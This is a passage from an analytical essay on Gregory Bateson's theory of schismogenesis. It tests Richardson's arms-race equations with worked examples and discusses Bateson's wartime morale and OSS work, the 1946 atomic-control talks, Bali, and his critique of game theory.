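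Adding the alliances' spending together also hides a poor fit. Under Richardson's assumptions, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the alliances' spending should approach a fixed size by smaller steps each year. In fact the gap widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then narrowed by 6.9. German and Austro-Hungarian spending hardly changed for two years while French and Russian spending climbed, and then it jumped by 28.6 in 1913. Separate coefficients for each alliance, or a delay in the response, might fix this, but either would add parameters that five years of budgets cannot determine. The sum fits well partly because it leaves out how each side's spending changed when the other's did, which is what a theory of mutual reaction most needs to explain.

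Later tests ran into similar problems. Smith notes that surveys of the research find limited time-series evidence for stable equations of this type. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Smith also points out that the equation would look the same if α represented bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a government adjusts towards a level it has chosen, instead of fatigue.

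Richardson warned against taking the model too literally, writing that the equations only describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) defended treating large groups as deterministic, provided one remembers that this is a caricature. He counted only three great arms races in history, too few for reliable statistics, and one of them was still going on.

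His warning distinguishes his model from game theory, whose players do stop to think. Rapoport saw the two approaches as complementary, because the strategic one takes each state's interests as given and does not explain how they arose. Richardson's equations do not explain this either. The coefficients k and α and the grievances g and h stay the same throughout the race, whereas Bateson thought that rivalry distorted the character of the rivals. To represent that, g or k would have to rise as the race went on.

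### Bateson's version of the equations

In his 1949 essay on Bali, Bateson wrote that Richardson's equations for rivalry gave a first approximation to symmetrical schismogenesis. He took them to mean that A's rate of arming is proportional to B's lead, (B − A). He thought boasting might follow a similar rule if anyone could measure it. For complementary schismogenesis he reversed the sign, making the response proportional to (A − B). A party that is ahead then pushes further ahead and a party that is behind retreats, which gives a mathematical counterpart to dominance and submission.

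Bateson did not solve the equations in the essay. When one does, the results do not match the theory. Write the rivalry as

dA/dt = k(B − A)

dB/dt = l(A − B)

and subtract the upper equation from the lower. The gap B − A changes at the rate −(k + l)(B − A), so it shrinks exponentially. If A starts at 10, B starts at 20 and both coefficients are 0.3, the gap falls from 10 to about 5.5 in a year and to 0.5 in five. A climbs towards 15 and B comes down towards 15, and there they stop. This would be an odd boasting match, in which the man who is winning becomes more modest. Bateson specified only what happens when the other side is ahead, so perhaps he meant the leader to stand still. In that case A simply climbs to 20 and the contest ends in a draw.

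The equations need something more to keep the rivals moving. Suppose that A wants to be ahead by m and B wants to be ahead by n:

dA/dt = k(B + m − A)

dB/dt = l(A + n − B)

The gap now settles at (ln − km)/(k + l). Substituting this into either equation shows that both sides then grow at the same constant rate, kl(m + n)/(k + l). With coefficients of 0.3 and a desired lead of 5 on each side, both add 1.5 units a year, so two rivals who start at 10 reach 25 after ten years. Neither ever gets the lead it wants, so the growth never stops. If A wants to lead by 5 and B is content to trail by 5, m + n is zero and the growth ends.

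Exponential growth returns if each side wants a lead in proportion to the other's strength. Smith mentions that before 1914 Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. Such a target grows with the other fleets. Suppose that each of two rivals wants 1.5 times what the other has, with the coefficients still at 0.3. Each then grows by 15 per cent a year, from 10 to about 45 in ten years. Whether symmetrical schismogenesis runs away may therefore depend on whether the rivals want to win by a fixed amount or by a multiple. Bateson's formula covers neither case, because in it each side wants only to catch up.

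Richardson's condition for stability explains why. In Bateson's rivalry equations, each side's response to the other's arms and the restraint from its own arms have the same coefficient, so kl equals αβ exactly. The system is on the border between settling and running away, and any cost at all tips it towards settling. Richardson had included such a cost. His own rivalry equations are

dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g

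dy/dt = L(x − y) − βy + h

Here the burden is in effect K + α on one side and L + β on the other, and their product is always greater than KL. With the same numbers as the earlier example, in which each side reached 44 (coefficients of 0.3, burdens of 0.2 and grievances of 1), both sides now fall from 10 towards 5. Richardson had no doubt that rivalry had some effect, but he concluded that these equations were "not an adequate description of the interaction between nations", because arms races do occur. That judgement appears in *Arms and Insecurity*, which reached a wide readership only in 1960, so Bateson may not have known of it.

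To describe a runaway rivalry, Bateson needed the equation Richardson attributed to fear, in which each side responds to the other's total arms rather than to the difference between their arsenals. This does some damage to Bateson's theory, because his own example was boasting, which has little to do with fear. But the equation is the same whatever motive lies behind the coefficient. A boaster satisfies it if he responds to the size of his rival's last boast, regardless of what he has already claimed for himself.

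### Dominance and submission

The complementary form does run away. With

dA/dt = k(A − B)

dB/dt = l(B − A)

the gap A − B grows at the rate (k + l)(A − B), which is exponential growth. Let A start at 11 and B at 10, with coefficients of 0.3. After five years A has about 20.5 and B about 0.5, and soon afterwards B goes below zero, which Bateson wanted, because it could stand for submission. If the two start exactly level nothing happens, but the slightest difference decides which of them will dominate. Thus, of the two formulas in the essay, the one for dominance and submission escalates and the one for rivalry does not.

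Bateson noticed that one formula was the negative of the other, and he was tempted to use this to explain his observation that a little symmetrical behaviour eases a badly unequal relationship. The algebra supports this explanation. If a squire and his villagers respond to each other with 0.3(A − B) and also compete with a strength of 0.1(B − A), the net response is 0.2(A − B), and the gap grows at 40 per cent a year instead of 60. The rivalry formula therefore describes quite well how competition reduces inequality, but it describes escalation badly. It also does not account for the disproportionate effect he had claimed for one cricket match a year, since in these equations a little competition has only a small effect.

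Richardson had equations for submission too, but Bateson thought they described something different. They contain a factor that slows a side's warlike effort as it falls behind and finally reverses it. Multiplying the response ky by 1 − σ(y − x), where σ measures submissiveness, has this effect. If σ is 0.05, a side 10 units behind responds half as strongly as it otherwise would, and a side more than 20 units behind starts to give way. Bateson wanted a "sharp and discontinuous reversal of sign". His own formula does not quite supply one, because k(A − B) passes smoothly through zero, so a party slightly behind submits only slightly. But it has no threshold, so the weaker side retreats however small the other's lead is.

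The version with a threshold may be the more useful one for arms races, because it allows symmetrical schismogenesis to turn into complementary schismogenesis. If both sides have the same coefficients and the same σ, subtracting the equations shows that the gap between them grows in proportion to its size, at the rate kσ(x + y) − k − α. While total arms are low, this rate is negative, and a side that falls behind catches up. Once the total exceeds (k + α)/(kσ), the rate is positive, and a small lead widens. In the runaway example, with k = 0.3 and α = 0.2, a σ of 0.05 puts this threshold at a total of about 33, which the two sides pass in just under three years. Until then they match each other, but afterwards any accident that puts one ahead starts to push the other towards submission. Richardson's 1951 title asks whether an arms race could end without fighting, and one side giving in like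 this would be one way.

### Climax

Bateson also objected to the shape of the curve that the equations produce. In Richardson's model, only something like fatigue holds a race back. If it is strong enough, the arming levels off, and if not, the arming accelerates forever. Bateson thought that the intensity of contests between people usually rises to a climax and then falls, as in orgasm, when a certain degree of bodily or nervous involvement releases the tension.

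He reached this idea partly through psychoanalysis. The analyst Erik Homburger, later known as Erik Erikson, had described modes of behaviour linked to the erogenous zones, such as intrusion and retention, and Bateson saw that all were themes for complementary relationships. Bateson had also written in *Naven* that falling in love might follow an exponential curve if it ever ran smoothly, and Richardson had independently made the same point in more formal terms. By 1949 Bateson thought that both curves must be replaced by one that peaks. He offered no measurements and relied on what he said everyone knew about people in simple contests.

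Bateson's objection changes the motive as well as the curve. In Richardson's model, each rival arms in response to the other's arms. Bateson suggested that the hope of release also draws rivals on and keeps them in contests it would be sensible to leave. He believed this hope was often powerful in war, although very few people in a modern war ever get the release. Such a motive would be hard to detect in a government's accounts. Spending by the four powers rose fastest in 1913, the last full year of peace, which is consistent with the war either cutting short an exponential curve or being the climax of a different one.

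## Morale, propaganda and the atomic bomb, 1942–1946

During the Second World War, Bateson applied his theory to the Allied war effort. From 1940 to 1942 he belonged to the Committee for National Morale, a private group that wanted to strengthen American resolve, according to the chronology in Harries-Jones's *A Recursive Vision* (1995). In his 1942 essay "Morale and National Character", he argued that people make the greatest effort when a situation appeals to their habitual ways of reacting, so anyone who wants to raise morale has to know those habits.

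### What spurs a nation on

Bateson thought it was not very useful to call the Germans submissive or the English aloof, because such words describe only one side of a relationship. He instead used much the same three complementary pairs as in his 1935 article, and assumed that every Western nation had all three but combined them in its own way. At meals in upper- and middle-class English families, the parents performed and the children listened in silence. In American families, the children showed off their independence and the parents watched.

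He thought this contrast explained a common misunderstanding between the two allies. An American who boasts wants approval of his independence, and he boasts only to people he rather likes. An Englishman associates performing with dominance, so he takes the boast as a claim to superiority. The boast may therefore start a rivalry that the American did not intend.

The essay also argued that in a complementary relationship, A tries harder when B looks weak, and B has to look strong to make A back down. Bateson called this character "bully-coward". In a symmetrical relationship, A tries harder when B looks strong or successful, and relaxes once convinced that B is weak. A show of strength will therefore subdue a complementary opponent but provoke a symmetrical one.

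Bateson believed that everyone was capable of both symmetrical and complementary responses, but that the British and Americans learned to suppress the complementary one. Adults and children met constant disapproval when they bullied or cringed, so they came to accept fair play and could not kick an underdog without guilt. As an example, he wrote that Dunkirk, where the British army escaped from France in 1940 after a heavy defeat, had raised British morale. But Britain also faced invasion that summer, and fear of it would have made people work harder whatever their upbringing.

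He thought that German society rested chiefly on dominance and submission, but that Germans disliked open submission almost as much as the British did and replaced it with a "parade-ground impassivity". He drew on a newly begun study of German life histories. One man recalled that his parents had expected him to click his heels and obey, while his sister could evade discipline, and insisted that obeying was the greater honour. One such memory cannot establish a national character, and Bateson conceded that his statements were "theoretical rather than empirical". He added that it would be hard to show even that Germans were more concerned with dominance than Americans.

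### Advertising defeats

Bateson drew practical advice from this contrast. If the enemy won a battle, newspapers should use the defeat as a challenge and not hurry to announce that the enemy's advance had been checked. He reasoned that morale mattered most just after a defeat, while the enemy was consolidating his position and preparing the next blow, and that smug reassurance would sap people's energy then.

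Bateson adjusted the advice for Americans, who had learned as children to show off their self-sufficiency and would lose heart if they heard only about disasters. He said their leaders should boast frankly of real successes but never make the enemy seem weak. He also advised treating all the enemies as a single enemy, because Western peoples think in opposites and would find finer distinctions disturbing.

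The advice about defeats has a cost that Bateson did not mention. Germans could learn of Allied defeats too, and if he was right about them, signs of Allied weakness would encourage them. His formulas from 1939 show what follows when the two kinds of character meet. Let A be the Allies' effort and G Germany's:

dA/dt = k(G − A)

dG/dt = l(G − A)

Both sides increase their effort while Germany is ahead, and the gap G − A changes at the rate (l − k)(G − A). If the Allies respond more strongly than the Germans (k > l), they catch up. With k = 0.3, l = 0.1 and starting levels of 10 for the Allies and 20 for Germany, the gap falls to about 3.7 in five years, and both sides eventually level off at 25. If the Germans respond more strongly, the gap widens without limit, and publicity about defeats cannot help the Allies catch up. Bateson's advice therefore assumes that k is larger than l, but he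 had no measurement of either.

### A peace that both sides could keep

Bateson wanted peace terms that Americans and Britons would fight for and that would bring out the best in their enemies. He thought a harsh treaty would do neither. The Allies might draw one up, but he expected them to tire within six months of holding down a defeated enemy, while the Germans, once they saw their role as submissive, would not stay in it without harsh treatment. He thought this had already happened with the milder Treaty of Versailles, which the victors failed to enforce and the Germans refused to accept.

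The equations give the same result with the lead reversed. Suppose the Allies finish the war at 25 and Germany at 15. Both then reduce their effort, but the Allies do so three times as fast, so their lead halves in about three and a half years and eventually disappears. German submission lasts only as long as the Allied lead, which victors of the symmetrical type do not maintain.

Bateson offered three alternatives to dominance. The nations might look for a dignified part that each could play while the others watched. They might organise relations around supplying food to a starving continent. Or they might set up a threefold structure in which the Allies and Germany would submit "not to each other, but to some abstract principle". The third idea resembles arrangements he had noticed in England, such as parents, nurse and child, or officers, sergeants and privates, in which the middle party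 teaches the lower one how to behave towards the upper. Bateson also thought an Englishman's humility before abstract standards softened his arrogance, at least in his own eyes.

Bateson did not name the principle or say who would interpret it. This is a serious gap, because the nurse works for the parents and the sergeant for the army. A defeated country might likewise think that a supposedly neutral principle served the victors.

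Events only partly supported his prediction. The American government replaced its punitive occupation policy in 1947, two years after the war, and later helped pay for West German recovery. But by then it wanted German industry to revive western Europe and strengthen it against the Soviet Union. Guilt about an underdog may have contributed, but a new common enemy is enough to explain the change. Bateson had listed a common enemy in 1935 among the things that can restrain a rivalry.

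### Radio and empire in South-East Asia

From 1943 to 1945 Bateson was a planner and regional specialist at the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. He served in Ceylon, India, Burma and China. The anthropologist David Price obtained one of Bateson's papers from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and discussed it in *Gregory Bateson and the OSS* (1998). The web page *Gregory Bateson and the Counter-Culture* (2019) reproduces long passages of Price's article alongside a conspiracy theory about the 1960s, which those passages do not support.

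Price writes that Bateson spent much of the war preparing and carrying out "black" radio propaganda from secret sites in Burma and Thailand. In a document at ibiblio's *Office of Strategic Services*, the OSS used "black" for propaganda attributed to a false source, and listed rumours, leaflets and poison-pen letters as other ways to spread it. According to Price, Bateson applied schismogenesis in this work "to help foster disorder among the enemy".

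That historian's summary is the main evidence that anyone deliberately provoked schismogenesis. Price does not name two groups that the broadcasts set against each other. A false broadcast can frighten or confuse its listeners without starting an exchange between them, so disorder alone would not be schismogenesis.

The position paper that Price obtained, from November 1944, shows Bateson using his ideas for the opposite purpose, to keep a hierarchy stable. He wanted the United States to have reliable allies in the region in twenty years' time, and he thought it would pay to make British colonial policy more flexible. He found two weaknesses in the pre-war empires:

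- Officials no longer learned enough from the people they ruled. Before 1914 every district commissioner had to interview villagers for surveys, and many officials had local mistresses. Afterwards the government relied more on statistics, and better public health allowed officials to bring their wives.
- The British did not delegate enough authority. They behaved like English parents, who expect children to watch and copy them, when they would have done better to behave like American parents, who watch their children's achievements.

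Bateson advised the OSS to collect what intelligence it could from the British while the alliance lasted, to study popular Indian films for clues to public feeling, and to continue training colonial officials. His most important recommendation drew on Soviet policy in Siberia, where, he wrote, the Russians had encouraged native peoples to revive their dances, music and literature, and had then admired the results. Where white rulers set themselves up as models instead, he expected people to use their traditions against those rulers, as Gandhi had done with the spinning wheel. He thought the OSS should not start native revivals itself but could gently make the British and the Dutch aware of the process.

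In the terms of his 1942 essay, the ruler still dominates but now watches, and the subject still submits but now performs. Bateson had found the same combination in the Russian tsar and his private ballet, whereas the Nazi leaders both dominated and showed off. Performing may give the weaker party some pride without giving it any power. Price objects that Bateson wanted to make colonial rule last, and the paper supports him, since Bateson advised changing administrators' attitudes and leaving the institutions as they were. The Siberian evidence is also poor. The Soviet government had collectivized the Siberian peoples' reindeer herds and persecuted their shamans, so fear may have kept the peace as much as admiration did. India became independent less than three years later, before anyone could have tested the proposal there.

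In 1935 Bateson criticised a committee for building its categories around the questions of colonial administrators, but in 1944 he was answering such questions himself. He had already seen the moral danger in 1942, when he asked whether social scientists who now had the techniques would "treat people as things", though he was thinking chiefly of the Nazis.

According to Price, Bateson felt uneasy about his wartime work after the war and again thought poorly of applied anthropology. This seems to have set him apart from his colleagues, as antropologi.info's review of a later book by Price reports that few anthropologists had doubts about using their subject in war. However, there is no sign of regret in the wartime documents, and in the first weeks after Hiroshima he was still recommending that the United States continue this kind of work.

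### Hiroshima and the indirect weapons

Bateson sent that recommendation from India to William Donovan, the head of the OSS, in a letter that Darling summarises in *The Birth of Central Intelligence*, an official CIA history. He predicted that the atomic bomb would be useless against subversion, guerrilla warfare, economic pressure and propaganda, and that nations would therefore turn to these methods. He argued that the army and navy could no longer defend the country alone, and that it needed a third agency, under the State Department, for clandestine, economic and psychological warfare.

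In NPR's *How Margaret Mead's research into utopias helped usher in the psychedelic era*, the historian Benjamin Breen connects this letter with the importance of psychological warfare in the Cold War. But Darling cites Bateson only as an example of those who thought the bomb made a permanent intelligence service urgent, and President Truman broke up the OSS that September. The letter shows that Bateson expected fear of the bomb to push nations into forms of competition that the bomb could not deter, rather than end their rivalry.

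A year later he wrote about the bomb again, this time for the scientists who had helped to build it. "The Pattern of an Armaments Race" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in two parts, "An Anthropological Approach" in September 1946 and "An Analysis of Nationalism" in October. He left it out of *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, although he said the book included almost everything he had written apart from longer works and items "too trivial or ephemeral".

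The subtitles suggest that he combined two subjects he had mostly treated separately until then: the mutual reactions that drive an arms race and people's attachment to their nations. They do not show how he connected the two or what remedy he offered, so we can only guess whether he supported or opposed any of that year's plans to control the bomb. The 1942 essay does offer a way to judge those plans, which is to ask what role each plan would have given each side.

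The Federation of Atomic Scientists wanted an international commission with the sole right to make atomic weapons and the right to inspect laboratories in any country, according to a text of the period in theleansubmariner's *Cold War Stories* (2026). The matter was urgent, according to the same text, because the only defence against the bomb was to strike first, and other nations might not believe that Americans found this unthinkable. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to the United Nations. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, said that the country would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first.

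An authority of this kind comes close to the threefold structure that Bateson had imagined for Germany, since both powers would submit to a third body. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have accepted inspection while the United States still had the only bombs. This would have temporarily put the Soviet Union in the submissive role of a complementary relationship, and Bateson had warned that a nation that sees itself in that role will not keep to a treaty without harsh treatment. Under the Soviet timetable, the Americans would have given up their bombs before they could be sure that nobody else was making any.

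Game theory can explain the deadlock without reference to pride. Whichever side moved first risked being cheated, and the temptation to cheat depended on what a lead was worth. In *Atomic Power and World Order*, a draft by Yale scholars, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) argued that beyond a certain point an atomic race offered only modest military advantage. They quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, as saying that it would not greatly matter whether the United States won such a race. If both governments had believed this, the situation would have been closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, and inspection might have been enough.

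The Yale scholars also thought that past arms races had come from worsening relations between nations that expected war, not from powerful new weapons. In Richardson's terms, the cause was grievances. In Bateson's theory, arming also worsens relations, so improving relations and limiting weapons would each help the other.

By September 1946 neither was happening. *The Dominating Atom* (1946), in The Spectator, reported silence from Russia and hints of "phantom" rockets exploding in Sweden, Eire and Italy, and argued that such hints gave the new weapon a psychological effect even in peacetime. If Bateson was right about the British and Americans, signs of Russian strength would make them try harder. The year ended without an agreement. Stalin had ordered urgent work on a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so a plan that gave the Soviet Union a more dignified role might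 also have failed.

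## Bateson against von Neumann's games, 1949–1966

While the American and Soviet governments were failing to agree on the bomb, Bateson, Wiener and von Neumann were attending the first Macy conferences on feedback, which Harries-Jones dates to 1946–1948. In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published the founding book of game theory, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Bateson thought the players in their theory resembled people in some societies much more than in others. He argued this in his 1949 essay "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State", drawing on his work with Mead in Bali from 1936 to 1938.

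Bateson had gone to Bali straight after finishing *Naven*, and he reported that he found no schismogenic sequences among the Balinese. He knew that readers would doubt this, because many social theories, including Marx's, hold that growing opposition between groups drives society. He therefore described how the Balinese avoided escalation before turning to games.

### Bali without a climax

The main exception to his claim was the play between parents and small children. A mother would tease or stimulate her child into excitement, and just as it flung its arms around her neck, her attention would wander. The child then usually worked itself up towards a tantrum. The mother enjoyed watching this, and if the child hit her, she brushed it off without anger. She might also suckle another woman's baby in front of her own child and enjoy its attempts to push the intruder away. Bateson concluded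 that Balinese babies had the ordinary human tendency to escalate, and that this treatment taught them to distrust it.

Adults had similar customs. Two men who had quarrelled would register their quarrel at the office of the Rajah's local representative, agreeing that whichever spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. They could cancel the agreement later, but nobody pressed them to make friends. Bateson thought this might hold the hostility at the level it had already reached. He called the result a plateau, rather than the climax he expected in most human contests. Balinese music also developed according to its formal structure without building to a climax. A storyteller would stop after a sentence or two and wait for a listener to ask about the plot, which broke the tension.

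Nobody could compete for rank. A person's place in the caste system was fixed, and so was a citizen's place in the village council. Someone who lost his membership through an offence went back to the same position if the council readmitted him. When strangers met, one asked the other "Where do you sit?", meaning which caste, and they could not talk freely until they knew.

The Balinese were careful over small sums and then spent their savings lavishly on a ceremony. Bateson compared this to what engineers call a relaxation oscillation, in which something builds up slowly and discharges at once, as a cistern fills and flushes. The few people who tried to go on getting richer seemed odd to their neighbours. The village had a rule that it "does not lose", so it would never sell an animal from its herd for less than it had paid, but nobody had to seek the highest price.

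### How steady was Bali?

According to the *Gregory Bateson* page on Monoskop, an arts and humanities wiki, Bateson and Mead studied the village of Bajoeng Gede and took about 25,000 photographs. The photographs richly document how mothers handled their children, but they cannot show that this handling made the children peaceable adults. Bateson admitted that anthropologists could not identify the learning involved and left the question to laboratory experiments. He also wrote that a large proportion of some 1,200 Balinese carvings showed a preoccupation with balance, but conceded that this was a subjective, Western judgement. He began the essay by saying that he had found no schismogenic sequences, but by the end he called them "rare". Only the weaker claim can be right, because he gave exceptions himself.

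His evidence about war was even weaker. The villagers of Bajoeng Gede told him that their old ditch had prevented fighting because enemies would reach it and go home. But Bateson and Mead collected such comments between 1936 and 1939, about thirty years after the Dutch had conquered the last independent Balinese kingdoms. Colonial rule may have kept the peace that Bateson credited to Balinese character. He mentioned that the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem had conquered the neighbouring island of Lombok in the early eighteenth century. He supposed that a very different psychology of warfare had developed there, but nobody had investigated it. If people with a Balinese upbringing became conquerors when they had the opportunity, their circumstances may explain the peace in Bali better than their upbringing does.

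*Schizophrenic Techniques*, an article in *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, criticises the picture more broadly. According to the article, Bateson thought the Balinese nonviolent and never recognised the approaching civil war, which "would claim millions of lives". That figure is too high if it refers to the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, for which most estimates lie between half a million and a million deaths across Indonesia. But Bali was among the worst-affected places, with about 80,000 deaths, roughly one in twenty of the population. Balinese militias did much of the killing, with the army's encouragement. The infants in Bateson's photographs would by then have been in their late twenties, so the upbringing he described did not protect their generation from mass violence.

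The hostility that had been growing for years between the island's Communists and Nationalists is a likelier case of schismogenesis than the massacres themselves, in which the army intervened and the victims could do little to retaliate. Bateson's observations still support the more modest conclusion that customs such as registering a quarrel or fixing everyone's rank can stop particular disputes from growing.

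### Players and people

Bateson pointed out that most sociology assumes that people try to get as much as possible of something. Economists took this to be value, and he admitted that his own theory had tacitly assumed that rivals maximise prestige or self-esteem. His criticism of von Neumann was therefore partly a criticism of *Naven*. He listed four differences between the players in von Neumann's games and human beings:

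| | Von Neumann's player | A human being |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Completely intelligent from the start | Learns, so the rules of the game enter the person's character |
| Values | Has one scale, such as money, on which more is always better | Has many values, and too much of a good thing may do harm |
| Time | Makes a finite number of moves, settles up and starts afresh | Faces a future with no such break, full of unknown factors |
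| Losing | Can lose for ever without going bankrupt, getting bored or leaving | Can be ruined, die or give up |

Bateson based his argument about values on the body's needs. Calcium cannot replace vitamins, and an amino acid cannot replace oxygen. An animal has to keep its supply of each within limits and gains nothing by piling up just one. He also doubted that an animal's preferences are always transitive. It might prefer A to B and B to C, yet not prefer A to C.

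Bateson noted that a society draws value from nature, so all its members can gain together. He also wondered whether Bali was what von Neumann called a non-essential game, in which people get nothing more by forming coalitions, but he did not pursue the idea. He did not accuse game theory of assuming that one player's gain must be another's loss, a mistake that critics still make. An essay excerpted on the website Bunk, for example, describes the theory as treating every human situation as one in which a rival has to lose.

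The Iatmul and twentieth-century Americans often behave as if they had only one value. Bateson argued that people have many values, but that a setting they recognise as competitive "inevitably" makes them behave this way.

Suppose two villages each hold a yearly festival and care about the music, the food and the beauty of the offerings. Then they start competing to build the taller tower of fruit. The villagers may like music as much as ever, but to win they have to neglect it, because their rivals may be putting all their effort into a tower. Von Neumann would work this out from the rules of the contest alone, without supposing that anyone's tastes had changed. Bateson thought a slower process was also at work. Children who grow up with the contest learn that height is what matters, and eventually they may prefer a tall tower to a good tune even when nobody is competing.

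He supported this only by citing a 1940 article, "The Cost of Competition", and "inevitably" is too strong. In Richardson's equations for an arms race, the cost of weapons continues to restrain the rivalry even as the race escalates. A competitor can also decide that winning is not worth the sacrifice. More plausibly, competition gives one value more weight than it had before, and the increase depends on how much there is to fear from losing.

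### The game with an umpire

Bateson then changed the game to make it more like Bali. He imagined a set of identical players who could go bankrupt and an umpire who wanted to keep them all in play. The umpire could change the rules or the odds of chance moves. The umpire would be in almost constant conflict with the players, since each was trying to win as much as possible.

He gave no numbers, but a simple gambling game shows what such an umpire could do. Two players have ten coins each and bet one coin at a time on a fair toss. On average, one of them is bankrupt after 100 tosses. Suppose the umpire instead adjusts the odds before every toss, so that a player's chance of winning equals the other player's share of the twenty coins. A player with ten coins then has an even chance, a player with five has three chances in four, and a player with one has nineteen in twenty. A coin still changes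 hands at every toss, but on average it takes more than half a million tosses to bankrupt anyone.

The game also illustrates a principle that Bateson took from the English cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A complex system lasts only if none of its variables increases without limit, which requires some of the others to be free to change. The players' holdings stay within bounds because the odds move. If someone fixes the odds at evens, a player again goes bankrupt after about 100 tosses. Bateson's own examples were a steam engine, which will not run steadily if someone clamps its governor, and a tightrope walker, who has to keep moving the pole to stay up.

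He next replaced the umpire with a village council made up of the players themselves, who would want to keep the system stable when in council but would go on competing in daily life. To apply this to Bali, he only had to suppose that people also valued balance in their dealings with each other. He thought this partly explained why the Balinese were so busy with ceremonies that brought them no profit. They kept their society steady by constant activity that did not build up to anything. This steadiness came with anxiety, because etiquette was so complicated that people always worried about making a mistake.

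Bateson found one thing that the village did increase without limit, its fines. A fine was usually very small at first, but it rose steeply if the offender delayed and became enormous if he seemed to be defying the village, which then expelled him until he gave in. The village might later excuse part of the fine. The council therefore kept the peace partly by threatening an escalation that no individual could match.

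Two great powers have nobody above them who could impose such a fine, and in a council of only the two rivals, the one that is ahead could block any controls. In the gambling game, a player with nineteen of the twenty coins has one chance in twenty of winning the next toss, but would have an even chance if the umpire stopped adjusting the odds. He therefore has good reason to vote against the umpire, and with only two players nobody can outvote him. In 1946 the United States had all the atomic bombs and proposed to give them up only after a system of control was working.

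Bateson thought a society could be stable without resembling Bali. The Iatmul were stable too, but they had vicious circles that would have escalated out of control without constant restraint. He distinguished three sources of restraint. Some other mechanism may take effect when rivalry reaches a certain intensity, as when a government limits economic competition. A cumulative process that draws people together may offset the one that divides them. Friction, fatigue and shortage of energy may hardly matter at first but increasingly limit the rivalry as it grows. Balinese villages, by contrast, intervened only from time to time. Rival states are much closer to the Iatmul, so the Balinese essay's discussion of an umpire is more useful to them than its discussion of mothers.

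### The letter to Wiener, 1952

By 1952 Bateson worried less about whether game theory described people correctly than about what it would do to those who used it. He wrote about this to Wiener on 22 September, in a letter that is among Wiener's papers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that *Schizophrenic Techniques* quotes at some length. He accepted that von Neumann had to produce a static theory before anyone could attempt a theory of change, and that the people at RAND probably gave useful short-term advice on intercepting enemy aircraft or "bamboozling hostile diplomats".

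Bateson objected to the long-run effects of applying game theory. He wrote that it reinforces the players' "acceptance of the rules and competitive premises" and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of dealing with each other. Diplomats would become more hostile, and people would come to see themselves and everyone else as "Von Neumannian robots". He suspected that these changes led in a "paranoidal" direction.

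The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose that two states would both prefer mutual restraint, and that with the payoffs used earlier, each should refrain as long as it puts the chance that the other is arming below one in three. An adviser to one state mistakes the situation for a prisoner's dilemma and recommends arming. The other state sees the new weapons, raises its estimate above one in three, and arms as well. To the adviser, this looks like proof that the rival always intended to arm. No one acted foolishly given what he believed, but the advice helped cause the arming that the adviser expected from the rival.

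However, both games in the example come from game theory, and an adviser who knew the difference between them could have warned against the mistake. The letter is stronger as a warning about careless use of the theory than as an argument against it, and Bateson gave no example of a diplomat whom the theory had made more hostile.

### Computers and the rules, 1966

Bateson returned to the subject on 21 April 1966 in a lecture at Sacramento State College, "From Versailles to Cybernetics". He told his audience that the Treaty of Versailles and the emergence of cybernetics were the two important historical events of his lifetime, and that he had deliberately left out the atomic bomb and the Second World War. He judged events by whether they changed people's attitudes. He compared most of history to weather, which makes a house warmer or cooler only until the thermostat returns it to the set temperature,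 and a change in attitudes to someone moving the dial.

Bateson argued that the victors at Versailles had changed the attitudes underlying relations between nations. The Germans surrendered after President Wilson's Fourteen Points had promised them lenient terms, and then received a harsh treaty. Bateson thought that this deceit demoralised German politics, led fairly directly to the next war and left later generations with a distrust they could not explain. In 1942 he had blamed the treaty's failure on victors who lacked the will to stay dominant, but now he blamed a broken promise. He was wrong to attribute the Fourteen Points to a trick by the publicist George Creel. Wilson had prepared them with academic advisers and announced them ten months before the armistice, and Creel mainly publicised them. Germans could still feel deceived, even if nobody had planned to deceive them.

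Bateson hoped cybernetics might help people understand such patterns, but he thought governments were already misusing it. He said the state departments of several countries were using game theory and computers to decide policy. They worked out what the rules of international politics seemed to be, fed in the distribution of weapons, strategic points and grievances, and asked the computer which move would give them the least chance of losing. If a government follows the advice, it also endorses the rules it fed in. Its rivals probably have computers too and do the same, so the rules become steadily more rigid. Bateson thought the problem with international politics was precisely that "the rules need changing".

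He supported this with the theory of logical types, which the philosophers Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had developed to separate statements from statements about them. "Let's play chess" is not a move in chess, and an offer of peace is likewise a message about the war rather than a manoeuvre in it. Bateson thought this was why people have always judged treachery in a truce more harshly than a trick in battle. Because of this distinction, a computer that compares the moves within a game will never recommend playing a different game unless someone has listed that as a move. He added that officials feel a little less responsible for a decision when a machine has recommended it.

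Oppenheimer felt a similar unease. In 1960, according to a second excerpt on Bunk, he asked what to make of a civilisation that could discuss killing almost everybody only "in prudential and game-theoretical terms". But Bateson did not name any government or decision that had gone wrong in the way he described. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on some new rules by then, including the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

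### What a game theorist can answer

Much of the case against von Neumann's players has a good answer. A payoff can reflect as many values as one likes. Let c be a person's supply of calcium and v the supply of vitamins, and suppose that the best amounts are 10 and 5. The payoff could then be

u = −(c − 10)² − (v − 5)²

which is highest when c is exactly 10 and v is exactly 5, and falls if there is too much of either. Someone who maximises u therefore does not maximise calcium or vitamins, and keeps both near their proper levels, as Bateson said animals do. One could write down the payoffs of a Balinese villager who prizes balance in the same way. Bateson's description was fairer to the parts of the 1944 book that he was discussing, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's analysis of coalitions assumed that players could pay each other in something like money.

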